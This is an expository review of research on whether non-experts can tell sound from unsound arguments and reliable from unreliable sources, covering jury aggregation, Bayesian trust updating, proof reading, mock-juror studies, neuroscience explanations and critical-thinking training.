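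Correlation can hurt too. Judges who are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest are right 60% of the time on average, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition. But a majority vote of 11 such judges would be right only 54% of the time, so one judge chosen at random would do better. The group's accuracy depends on whether most judges are right on the particular kind of question they face, and an average can hide the kinds that most get wrong.

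These calculations also assume that nobody discusses the answers before voting. In a discussion, a single knowledgeable judge might convince the rest, as happens with the bat and ball. But the others would have to know enough to recognize that she was right, which is Laughlin and Ellis's condition.

If we knew that a group of judges was right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, we could do the opposite of what each of them advised and be right 60% of the time. But it is hard to find out how reliable they are without already knowing some of the answers.

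### Judging a source without knowing the answer

A novice who can't assess an argument has the same difficulty assessing the person who makes it. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extend the Bayesian account to cover the source's reliability, so in principle a novice could rely on that instead of judging the argument, but he would first have to estimate how reliable the source is.

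The straightforward way to judge a source is to compare its past claims with what turned out to be true, as the makers of the pregnancy test did. This requires enough observable outcomes. A witness in a trial usually testifies about a single event, and the jury may never learn what happened. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that even an observable outcome can take some knowledge to interpret. A patient who feels better soon after his doctor sends him home may conclude that the doctor was right, even though he could have had a small heart attack.

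Without outcomes to go by, people can judge a source by whether its claims seem plausible. If someone says that the Earth is flat, we become slightly more inclined to believe it, but our trust in him falls by more. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes further findings that people do this. The method seems sensible, and some philosophers have considered it the rational way to treat testimony.

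Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, ran computer simulations using a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In the model, a source repeatedly tells a simulated listener, or agent, that a claim is true or that it is false. After each report, the agent uses Bayes' rule to revise both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source, meaning its estimate of how often the source is right.

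Suppose the agent starts with no opinion about the claim and thinks the source is right two thirds of the time on average. The source says the claim is true, and the agent's belief rises from 50% to 67%. Its trust stays the same, because it had no expectation for the report to confirm or contradict. The source then repeats the claim. This time the report matches what the agent believes, so its belief rises to 80% and its trust to 70%. After a third report, the agent is 90% sure of the claim and its trust in the source is 75%.

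The agent now trusts the source more because the source agreed with a belief that the source itself had produced. All these numbers would be the same if the source were lying every time. If the agent had known enough about the subject to start out 95% sure that the claim was false, the first report would have raised its belief in the claim only from 5% to about 10%, and lowered its trust in the source from 67% to 52%.

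In the main simulations, each agent received ten reports. The researchers varied how reliable the source really was and averaged the results over many runs. For comparison, some agents never revised their trust and kept assuming that the source was right about two thirds of the time. Agents that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than these, and were slightly less accurate when the source was quite reliable. Both kinds failed when the source was usually wrong, although the model allowed for such sources. A year later, von Sydow and colleagues called these results "disastrous" for the method.

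Background knowledge helped to some extent. When agents already knew how often claims of that sort were true, those that revised their trust did somewhat better than those that didn't, though errors remained large under many conditions. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, concludes that the method can be better than a fixed guess if the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavorable conditions. A listener with confident but false beliefs would come to distrust the sources that could correct him.

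Hahn and colleagues explain that agents with a fixed guess did so well because misjudging the strength of evidence often does little harm, as long as one is right about which conclusion it supports and the pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who consistently underrates good arguments will still reach the truth if he hears enough of them. This suggests that a listener needs only rough knowledge of a subject, enough to tell whether a reason counts for or against a conclusion. If he has that backwards, each new argument will take him further from the truth.

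Another problem appeared in their 2024 simulations, where all the agents started out undecided and aimed to be accurate. Among those that revised their trust, some became almost certain the claim was true and others almost certain it was false, even when they never communicated with one another. This never happened to agents that kept their trust fixed and didn't communicate. Once an agent leans toward the wrong conclusion, it begins to treat accurate reports as a sign that the source is unreliable.

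These agents are much simpler than people. They consider only one claim, hear no reasons for it, and treat every report as new evidence, even if the source is only repeating itself. A person usually hears the same source on several subjects and may know something about one of them. A pharmacist with chest pain could ask her doctor about drug doses before deciding whether to believe him about her heart. How much this helped her would depend on whether doctors who are right about doses are usually right about hearts too.

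## Can people tell sound from unsound arguments in a field they do not know?

The earlier calculation used an invented novice who accepted 80% of both sound and unsound arguments. Researchers have tested real people by showing them good and bad arguments about public policy, mathematics, psychology and biology, and have sometimes shown the same arguments to experts. Most novices did somewhat better than the invented one, but how much better depended on what was wrong with the argument.

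### Strong and weak arguments about the environment

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested whether people who know more about a topic respond differently to strong and weak arguments. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two more to list what they had done to help preserve it. They divided the students into three groups by the number of items they had listed. Students in the lowest group listed fewer than four items, and those in the highest listed more than six.

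A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation, which most of the students favored. Some read strong arguments, such as that environmental rules slow growth and cost jobs, backed by sources like the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read weak ones, such as that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to enjoy nature, backed by people like a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each argument had a short version and a long one, which was about twice the length but said essentially the same thing.

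On a 15-point scale, the students who knew most moved about 1.1 points further toward the speaker's view after strong arguments than after weak ones. The length of the arguments made almost no difference to them. The students who knew least moved about 1.5 points further after long arguments than after short ones. They also moved slightly further after weak arguments than after strong ones, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

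Yet the least knowledgeable students could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. They rated the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 for quality and the weak ones about 6.4, much as the most knowledgeable students did. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students noticed superficial signs of quality, such as whether the support came from a newspaper or a friend's father, but were not sure enough of their judgment to let it change their opinions. They had few beliefs of their own to check the arguments against.

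The experiment was small, with 8 to 14 students for each combination of knowledge, strength and length. The main test of whether the effect of argument strength depended on knowledge narrowly missed statistical significance, although a test for a steady trend across the three groups was significant. Students who can list more about a topic also tend to care more about it, so some of the difference may be due to interest. The difference probably wasn't due to general diligence, because the number of items students listed on an unrelated topic didn't predict how they responded.

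The researchers also counted the students' beliefs without checking whether they were correct, and chose the arguments by testing them on people beforehand. A "strong" argument in this experiment is therefore roughly one that people find strong when they think about it. The results suggest that knowledge makes people more responsive to quality they can already recognize, but provide little evidence about flaws that only an environmental economist would see.

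### Purported proofs

Mathematicians can usually settle whether an argument is sound. In 2003, Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four purported proofs and found that, without help, they did no better than chance. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave those four proofs and two others, with no time limit, to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. The students had done well in mathematics at school and had taken two semesters of courses that used proofs, so they were novices only by comparison with the professionals.

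The first four proofs were all supposed to show that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. One starts with the assumption that *n*² is a multiple of 3, immediately followed by *n* = 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion that *n* is a multiple of 3. The remaining lines are correct algebra that leads back to that conclusion. All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, but 11 of the 18 students accepted it.

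Another proof was supposed to show that there are infinitely many prime numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. It relied on the claim that every number with this remainder is divisible by a prime that also has it. This is false because 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Again, all the mathematicians rejected the proof, and 8 students accepted it.

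| Purported proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a conclusion that its own algebra contradicts | 0 | 9 |
| Assumes what it is supposed to prove | 0 | 11 |
| Relies on a false claim about remainders | 0 | 8 |
| Proof by contradiction that the Seldens considered sound | 7 | 11 |
| Very short, with the key step unexplained | 5 | 4 |
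| Calculus argument with unstated assumptions | 6 | 11 |

The students accepted the three clearly mistaken proofs 52% of the time and the one that the Seldens considered sound 61% of the time, a truth advantage of only 9 percentage points. The mathematicians' advantage was 58 points. These figures are rough because they rest on a single sound proof. Inglis and Alcock chose not to score the answers because mathematicians can reasonably disagree about the last three proofs.

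The mathematicians disagreed about the proofs, which surprised some people in the field. The Seldens had written that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" about whether a proof is valid, though they had not tested this. When Keith Weber gave their four proofs to eight mathematicians in 2008, one or two dissented from the majority on two of the proofs. At Loughborough, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected even the proof that the Seldens called "The Real Thing". One complained that it had most of the right ingredients but in the wrong order. Others objected to the calculus argument on mathematical grounds. One pointed out that it depended on how its author had defined logarithms and exponentials, and the proof didn't include those definitions.

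Some of the mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw, or they may have had different standards for how much a proof can leave to the reader. Inglis and Alcock could not tell which. The very short proof shows why standards might differ. It goes directly from "*n* × *n* is a multiple of 3" to "*n* is a multiple of 3". This step is correct because 3 is prime, but it would fail with 4 in place of 3, since 2 × 2 is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A mathematician who accepts the step can supply the missing warrant, while one who rejects it may think the main purpose of the proof was to supply that warrant.

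An eye-tracker recorded where everyone looked. The two groups spent about the same time on the proofs, but the students spent 55% of it looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighboring lines. In the proof about primes, they did this especially where one line was supposed to follow from the line before. The students did so too, but much less. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated warrants that connect the lines. Eye movements can't show what a person is thinking, but this explanation fits the verdicts.

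The students already had the knowledge they needed to reject the proof about primes. They could have tested its false claim on small numbers. The claim holds for 5 but fails for 9, the next number to try. They seem to have lacked the habit of stopping at such a claim and asking why it should be true, which is closer to a lack of skill than a lack of facts. Telling people to check a proof may not produce this habit. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found almost no difference between how people read a proof when asked to check it and when asked to understand it.

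In another study, Weber (2010) found that few successful undergraduates thought a list of examples could prove a general claim, but many accepted invalid arguments set out as deductions. They had learned what a proof should look like, which helped them reject only arguments that lacked that form.

### Flawed studies in court

Judges and jurors often have to assess research in fields they have never studied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose any that judges let through.

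McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether jurors could recognize a badly designed study. Adults eligible for jury service read about a woman suing her employer over sexual harassment. A psychologist testified for her about an experiment on whether sexualized advertisements change how men behave toward women. In the sound version of the experiment, some men saw sexualized advertisements and others saw ordinary ones. A woman who didn't know which they had seen then interviewed them.

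The researchers also wrote three flawed versions. In the first, all the men saw sexualized advertisements, so there was no *control group* to compare them with. In the second, one woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualized advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so any difference in the men's behavior might have been due to the interviewer, a problem called a *confound*. In the third, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected how she treated him or what she noticed.

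The mock jurors rated the study without a control group as worse than the sound one. They did not rate the other two flawed versions reliably lower. None of the flaws affected their verdicts.

A later experiment suggests that they probably noticed the details that made the other versions flawed. Mock jurors read about a child-abuse trial in which an expert described a study of how misleading questions affect children's memories. In the confounded version, the researchers had asked some children neutral questions about the main events and others misleading questions about minor details, so either difference could have explained the results. Of the jurors who read this version, 86% later identified which children had been asked about minor details. In another version, the interviewer knew what results to expect, and 90% of the jurors who read it remembered that she did. But jurors didn't rate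 either flawed study reliably lower than the sound one. They remembered the facts but apparently lacked the warrant that makes such facts a reason for doubt. With 223 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

People don't always notice even a missing control group. In a 2008 study by McAuliff and Kovera, only people who enjoy thinking hard noticed it. Kovera draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the research as a whole in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, where she lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognize. She also reports that a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors see that a control group was missing, but did not help them see that a psychological test was unreliable or failed to measure what it was supposed to.

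Judges did no better in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000), which asked them whether they would admit the harassment expert's testimony. They would have admitted the sound study 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the one without a control group, 17% for the confounded one and 24% for the one with a biased interviewer. The average for the three flawed studies is also about 17%, so the judges were strict but admitted sound and flawed studies at about the same rate. Whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study made no difference.

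Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded one lower. But the two groups did not differ in their ratings of the study without a control group or the one with a biased interviewer. Training seems to have helped judges recognize confounding but not the other two flaws, though the researchers did not assign judges to training, so the trained judges may have differed in other ways.

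Lawyers read the same materials, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. This is not surprising, since lawyers have good reason to challenge any evidence that could hurt a client. But they also questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones, which is more telling. If lawyers attack good and bad studies alike, a jury can't learn much about a study's quality from a lawyer's attack on it.

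Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, compared people with and without research training more directly. They recruited about 180 people with doctorates and about 180 without. All participants studied a glossary of research terms and had to pass a test on it before reading short criminal cases in which a lawyer cited research on false memories to cast doubt on a witness.

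People with and without doctorates both trusted a study of about 1,000 people more than a study of about 10. On a 100-point scale, the difference was 23 to 27 points for people with doctorates and 10 to 16 for those without. People with doctorates also had more confidence in replications, which repeat an earlier study, and in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, than in a single original study. People without doctorates trusted all three about equally, although they had just passed a test on what the terms meant. They may have understood the definitions without seeing why repeating a study should make its result more trustworthy.

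Neither group gave more weight to *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data. This may not be a mistake. Wiechert and colleagues note that a vague plan offers little protection against bias and that preregistered findings don't necessarily replicate more often.

None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was, even when the study had only 10 participants. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the unchanged verdicts in the mock-juror experiments. People with doctorates knew that a study of 10 people is weak evidence, but they did not apply this when judging guilt. They may have thought that general research on memory was little help in judging whether a particular witness was right.

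### Explanations that explain nothing

Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it more when another male is nearby. One explanation is that they are territorial and bob their heads as a threat. Another is that they are looking for mates, and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The second explanation only repeats that the lizards bob their heads and adds when they do it. A reader who knows nothing about lizards can see that it doesn't explain why they do it more near another male.

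Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, used this example and 23 others from six sciences, from physics to social science. They asked 259 students and online workers to rate explanations from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, and participants preferred the good ones in all six sciences. This is the clearest evidence that untrained people can judge explanations in fields they don't know. But they were too generous, rating explanations that explained nothing slightly above neutral.

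The research behind this experiment began with a 2008 study that had a less encouraging result. Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave good and bad explanations of psychological findings to 81 novices, to students taking a neuroscience course, and to experts. The bad explanations were circular, restating the finding in other words, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The researchers also added irrelevant neuroscience to some of the explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that these additions mostly repeated the finding in terms of the brain.

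The novices were quite good at telling good explanations from bad ones when no neuroscience was included. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made them much worse at this, mainly because it made the bad explanations seem better. It also swayed students on the neuroscience course, but not the experts. KNKX (2013), a public radio station, described this contrast in an article on the research. The experts even thought that the neuroscience made the good explanations worse. The students' limited training did not protect them, perhaps because they had learned that the brain matters to psychology before they had learned to tell when a fact about the brain explains anything.

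The study didn't use any pictures of brains, as Farah and Hook (2013) point out in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, though people have often cited it as evidence that such pictures mislead the public. They also point out that there is little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive. *Critiquing a Classic*, a blogger's review in Discover, raised the more basic problem that nobody can say whether a given difference on a rating scale is large or small.

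Later experiments partly answer this question. In 2015, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins followed up the original study with *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who had to choose between a good explanation and a bad one usually chose the good one. They had trouble only when the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience and the good one did not. Plain references to the brain had the same effect as technical terms.

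In the experiment on six sciences, Hopkins and colleagues added irrelevant details from a more basic science to half of the explanations, such as a sentence about testosterone for the lizards. These details raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26, an increase less than a fifth as large as the gap between good and bad explanations. The researchers kept the explanations almost equal in length, so people weren't just responding to extra words, as Wood's less knowledgeable students may have done. The online workers were more easily impressed by bad explanations, which they rated 0.52 without the added details and 0.99 with them, but they still rated the good ones much higher. On this evidence, irrelevant science makes novices worse at judging explanations, but they can still tell good ones from bad.

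### Which flaws outsiders catch

Outsiders are best at spotting flaws that break a rule they already use in everyday life. If a friend says that a cold remedy works because everyone who took it got better, most people can see that those who took it would have recovered anyway. The same reasoning would lead a juror to notice that a study has no control group. People also know from experience that 10 cases are less convincing than 1,000, that a car company's director may not be the best authority on the environment, and that repeating a statement doesn't explain it.

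People who do not know a field more often miss a flaw when recognizing it requires a rule they would have to learn from the field. They may see that an interviewer knew what results to expect, or that different interviewers questioned different groups, without realizing that either could have produced the result. They may not wonder whether a psychological test is reliable or why a step in a proof should follow. They may also overlook some evidence that should reassure them, such as a successful replication.

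Technical language can hide even a familiar kind of flaw. People can usually spot a circular explanation in a sentence about lizards, and assuming one's conclusion is much the same mistake. But most of the Loughborough students, who had studied far more mathematics than most people, missed it in algebra. To notice that two lines mean the same thing, a reader has to follow both well enough to compare them.

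In the experiments with explanations, the bad ones were also easy to spot because they were circular. Suppose a bad explanation had instead said that male lizards bob their heads to judge how far away a rival is. This proposes a definite mechanism and has some support from other animals, since owls bob their heads to judge distance. A biologist who studies anoles could say why it is wrong. Other readers would have to choose between two explanations that both make sense, and the wording would not help them.

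## Is it knowledge of the subject or skill in argument that novices lack?

The Loughborough students who accepted the faulty proof about primes already knew enough to reject it. A course in argument might have helped them with proofs and much else. The mock jurors who overlooked the biased interviewer needed to learn something about experiments, because they did not know the relevant rule of research design.

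Teachers have debated for decades whether people need more help with the subject or with argument. They usually debate whether schools can teach critical thinking, the careful judging of claims and arguments, as a general skill or only within subjects such as biology and history.

### Two views of critical thinking

The philosopher John McPeck argued in the 1980s that critical thinking cannot be a general skill, because thinking is always about something and what counts as a good reason depends on the subject. A chess player who judges positions well has learned a great deal about chess, and we have no reason to expect her to judge tax law well.

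The psychologist Daniel Willingham reaches a similar view from experimental evidence. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, he notes that literary critics and mathematicians have different norms for good evidence and valid argument. He also reports that when researchers tested whether students could apply general lessons in thinking to new problems, they found either no benefit or a modest one that soon faded. *Is Critical Thinking a General Talent?*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives the example of 12-year-olds who can find mistakes in long division but can't use that skill to decide how much food and water gerbils need.

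Some of the evidence on this side is less relevant. *Why students should not be taught general critical thinking skills* (2017), a London School of Economics blog post, cites a review of more than 130 papers on brain training. The review found no evidence that practicing mental skills without any subject matter brings broad benefits. Downes objects in *On Teaching Critical Thinking* that brain-training games are not critical thinking. That seems right, and we can infer little about lessons in argument from the failure of such games.

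The best-known defender of general teaching is the philosopher Ennis. He and other generalists accept that people need to know about a subject to reason well about it, and that fields use arguments in different ways. But they think some mistakes are the same in every field. A circular argument proves nothing in either law or biology, so someone who has learned to spot one in law should have a head start in biology. Downes adds that we almost always know something about a subject, so a general skill nearly always has something to work with. Even Willingham allows that some principles of thinking apply across fields.

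In 1989, Ennis separated three claims that people make when they say critical thinking is specific to a subject. The first is that people need background knowledge and rarely carry a skill from one domain to another without practice. The second is that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. The third, McPeck's, is the conceptual claim that "general critical thinking" makes no sense because all thinking has a subject. Ennis found valuable insights in the first two claims but complained that nobody had said clearly what a domain, a field or a subject is. The definition matters because a psychologist who reads a medical trial is outside her subject if the subject is medicine, but not if it is the design of experiments.

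*In Defence of Generalisation* (2013) argues that the two positions are complementary and that teachers can use both. But the positions still lead to different predictions about a skilled arguer in an unfamiliar field. Suppose the patient with chest pain is an experienced trial lawyer who knows no medicine. She should judge her doctor's arguments about as badly as any other patient if McPeck is right, but better if Ennis is right, at least when the fault is one she has met in court. She might notice that the doctor has drawn a firm conclusion from one normal recording and ask whether one is enough, though neither view implies that she would know the answer.

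To test this, researchers would have to compare skilled and unskilled arguers who know equally little about a subject. They would also need some arguments that are faulty in form and others that fail because of facts known only in the field. The best-known experiment does part of this.

### Psychologists and first-year students

In *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts*, von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2016) compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 scientists, all psychologists who had a doctorate or were close to finishing one. Von der Mühlen's dissertation, *Fostering Students’ Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature* (2018), gives the full details.

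Everyone read two texts of nearly 400 words about theories of smoking. Each text contained 22 statements, which the participants marked as plausible or implausible. Five of the statements were weak arguments, each with a different common fallacy: a contradiction, circular reasoning, an example that doesn't fit, a choice between two options when there are more (a false dichotomy), and a conclusion that generalizes too far. The circular argument was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. The participants read one text silently and thought aloud while reading the other. They then tried to name the fallacy in each statement they had rejected. In a separate task, they had to pick out Toulmin's parts of an argument, such as the claim and the warrant, in short texts.

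| | First-year students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All statements judged correctly | 71% | 81% |
| Strong arguments accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Weak arguments rejected | 58% | 76% |
| Weak arguments matched with the right fallacy | 39% | 60% |
| Parts of an argument identified | 42% | 66% |
| Judgments that tested whether the reason supported the claim | 12% | 47% |
| Judgments that relied on intuition | 44% | 27% |
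| Average time per statement | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |

The students accepted 81% of the strong arguments and 42% of the weak ones, a truth advantage of 39 percentage points. The scientists' advantage was 61 points. Nearly all the difference came from the weak arguments, and the small gap on strong ones could easily be due to chance.

The spoken comments suggest why. One student said the nicotine argument just didn't sound plausible, but she couldn't say why. A scientist pointed out that "sensitive" and "susceptible" mean basically the same thing, so the reason added nothing to the claim. Another student didn't discuss the reason and said that some people are simply more addicted than others. Participants were right 90% of the time when they checked whether the reason supported the claim, and 75% of the time when they didn't. After the researchers adjusted for how often each person checked,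 the scientists' lead shrank by about a quarter on the statistical measure used in the study.

The students found warrants especially hard to identify and got only a quarter of them right. People who were better at finding the parts of an argument also tended to be better at judging arguments, with a correlation of .47.

### Why the scientists did better

These results can't show how much knowledge of a subject helps, because the test left out the arguments for which knowledge matters most. The researchers chose fallacies that they describe as "rather blunt" and that people can detect without training in argument. They also told everyone to judge the quality of the arguments and to ignore what they knew or thought about smoking. The scientists did better by using a method that would work on any topic, which seems to support the generalists, but the researchers had designed the test to require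 little else.

Jarrett (2016) concludes in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* that the scientists' skill seems to come from an ability to "forget what they know" and judge an argument on its merits. This goes too far, because the scientists were following instructions, which the students followed less well. A cardiologist who forgot what she knew about troponin would be worse at judging whether a patient is having a heart attack.

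The comparison also can't separate skill from other differences between the groups. The scientists were nine years older on average, and universities had selected them for doing well in psychology. They may also have tried harder, as Jarrett points out. They spent about 40% longer on each statement, and the researchers paid them 25 euros an hour while offering the students course credit or 8 euros. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Each person also judged just ten weak arguments.

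Taking extra time may have been part of the skill. Münchow, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts*, gave a longer version of the test to 225 students and found that correctly rejecting a weak argument took more effort than accepting a strong one. To reject an argument with confidence, readers have to check that they have understood it and that no unstated assumption would rescue it. Someone who reads quickly and notices nothing odd will usually accept the argument.

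The biggest gap in the 2016 experiment is that it included no arguments from outside psychology. If the same scientists had also judged arguments about geology, we could see how much of their lead remained. Von der Mühlen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how general the scientists' skill is. Münchow and colleagues describe the ability to evaluate arguments as general but say people acquire it within a particular discipline. That is a reasonable guess, but their test also used only psychology texts.

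### Judging the claim and skipping the link

People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is true. Shaw (1996), in *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, asked people to evaluate arguments from newspaper and magazine editorials. They were more likely to object that a reason or conclusion was false than that the reason didn't support the conclusion. In a second experiment, participants were also slower and less successful at forming objections to the link between reason and conclusion than to the statements.

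We would expect this if people rely mostly on the plausibility check. A reader can compare a single statement with his background beliefs almost without effort. To test the link between a reason and a conclusion, he has to keep the two apart in his mind and ask whether the reason could be true and the conclusion false. The patient with chest pain would have to imagine someone with a normal recording who is still having a heart attack.

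Shaw found that people raised more objections to the link between reasons and conclusions after doing fairly simple tasks. One task was to rate how well the reasons supported the conclusion. Another was to rate how believable the reasons and conclusions were, which perhaps made people consider each part separately. Identifying the reasons and conclusions had a similar effect. These tasks didn't teach anyone a new fact about the subjects of the editorials, so the readers must already have known enough to make at least some of the objections.

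Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) found the same weakness in college and high-school students, using arguments with only a claim and one reason. A short tutorial on how to evaluate arguments improved performance, but students learned to judge the connection between claim and reason only if they also received immediate feedback while they practiced.

### Checking the form alone

People can check some arguments without knowing anything about their subject. If all glarks are mibs and no mibs are tall, then no glarks are tall, and this must be true whatever the made-up words "glark" and "mib" mean. But if all glarks are mibs and some mibs are tall, it doesn't follow that some glarks are tall. A reader can see this by substituting familiar terms. All cats are animals and some animals are dogs, but no cats are dogs.

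People's beliefs about a conclusion affect their judgment of whether it follows from the premises, an effect psychologists call *belief bias*. In a 1983 study, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. People accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was not. They therefore accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Even so, they accepted valid arguments about 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones on average, which means they were checking the form to some extent.

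In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) gave students one-sentence arguments, closer to everyday ones, about spanking and television violence. They asked whether the reason in each argument supported the claim. One unsound argument was that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them. The reason may be true, but it is irrelevant to the claim.

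In the first experiment, 40 students with firm views on both topics were more willing to accept arguments for their own side, whether or not the arguments were sound. But their beliefs did not reliably affect how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones. (Abendroth and Richter found much the same for single claims about disputed issues such as climate change.) A second experiment, with 118 students, included some with no firm view, who were no better at the task.

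Wolfe and Kurby also gave everyone a 20-question test on the research into each topic. In these two experiments, the students who knew more of the research were no better at judging the arguments. In a third, students who knew more were better only at judging arguments against their own view. These results are perhaps the most direct evidence that people can judge whether a reason is relevant without special knowledge of the subject.

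This evidence is limited, however, because most people know a good deal about children and television from ordinary life, and can see without reading any research that commenting on a show isn't violence. The students also didn't do especially well. On television violence, their average scores on the researchers' measure of accuracy were .45 for arguments that it causes real violence and .82 for arguments that it doesn't. A judge with no bias toward accepting or rejecting arguments would score .45 by accepting about 59% of sound arguments and 41% of unsound ones, and .82 by accepting about 66% and 34%.

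People also apply the standards they know inconsistently. Von der Mühlen describes a Dutch experiment by Hoeken and van Vugt in which participants had to defend a position in a debate. Participants properly tested arguments from analogy or expert opinion only when the arguments went against their side, so they must have known what to check.

### Can people learn to check the link?

If novices lack a general skill, training should improve it. Two experiments in von der Mühlen's dissertation tested this with psychology students, each using a speed-reading course for comparison.

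In one study of 53 students, the training group spent about an hour learning to identify the parts of an argument. They watched two videos in which a speaker analyzed arguments, then practiced on 12 more with feedback. Afterwards, they identified 64% of warrants correctly, compared with 41% in the speed-reading group. But the training did not improve their overall score for identifying parts, except among students with good grades. It also didn't make them any better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

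The other experiment, with 27 students, tested direct training in judging arguments. The training group learned to ask whether the reason was relevant to the claim and studied the five fallacies. In one example, a visitor spent two rainy weeks in Manchester and concluded that England is a very rainy country. The students then practiced on a text about why people are attracted to each other, with feedback after each answer. They later judged arguments in other texts better than the speed-reading group did. Their truth advantage was higher because they accepted fewer weak arguments. They had not simply become more suspicious, since both groups accepted almost the same share of strong arguments, 88% and 87%.

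The test texts were about smoking and self-awareness, so the students could apply what they had learned to new topics. But all the texts came from psychology and contained the five fallacies the students had just studied. Four weeks later, the trained students were no better than the others. Von der Mühlen also reports that this training helped students identify the parts of arguments. But the coefficient she gives for that effect is negative, which would mean the trained students did worse, so either the number or the conclusion must be wrong.

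In a later study, *Lasting benefits of a web‑based training in understanding informal arguments*, Wertgen, Münchow and colleagues (2025) found that students who took a 45-minute online course on the structure of arguments were still better at identifying it four weeks later. But only 31 of the 100 students who began the study took the final test, and those who stayed may have been the keenest. The students who started weakest gained the most, whereas in von der Mühlen's experiment the strongest students did. The course taught students to understand the structure of arguments, so its success doesn't show that they became better at judging arguments.

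Broader training has been less successful. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment in which 149 students took a short course on either rational thinking, including common biases, or effective reading. Students who thought more rationally at the start tended to judge arguments better (a correlation of .30). The course on rational thinking improved students' scores on a test of rational thinking, but both groups improved equally at evaluating arguments, perhaps because they were taking that test for the second time. *Improving argumentation quality on MOOC discussion forums* found that teaching people in an online management course to identify claims and justifications had no significant effect on the arguments they wrote.

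These courses were all short, and an hour may be too little to change how someone reads. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* describes a semester-long university course in which students diagrammed the arguments in academic texts, practicing for at least 10 hours a week with detailed feedback. They improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. This is better evidence for the generalists, because the questions cover many topics. But the questions include the facts a reader needs, so the result doesn't show whether the students would also do better when a crucial fact is missing.

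Willingham seems mostly right that skills don't transfer easily. People improve at what they practice, and often at little else. But they can practice testing whether a reason supports a claim, which is useful in any subject where they understand both well enough.

### What carries over to a new subject

A reader who understands the words can spot a contradiction or a circular argument in any field. The nicotine argument, for example, fails regardless of how nicotine works.

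Spotting the other three fallacies depends more on knowing the subject. To recognize a false dichotomy, a reader has to think of another possibility. If a doctor says a pain must come from either the heart or the stomach, most patients could suggest a pulled muscle, but fewer would think of a blood clot in the lung. To see that an example doesn't fit, a reader has to know what it is supposed to illustrate.

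Whether a generalization goes too far depends on how much the things it covers vary. We can learn little about England's weather from two weeks in Manchester. But a chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper can reasonably generalize to all copper, because pure samples of the same metal melt at nearly the same temperature. Both arguments go from one case to many, so only someone who knows about weather and metals can tell which is sound.

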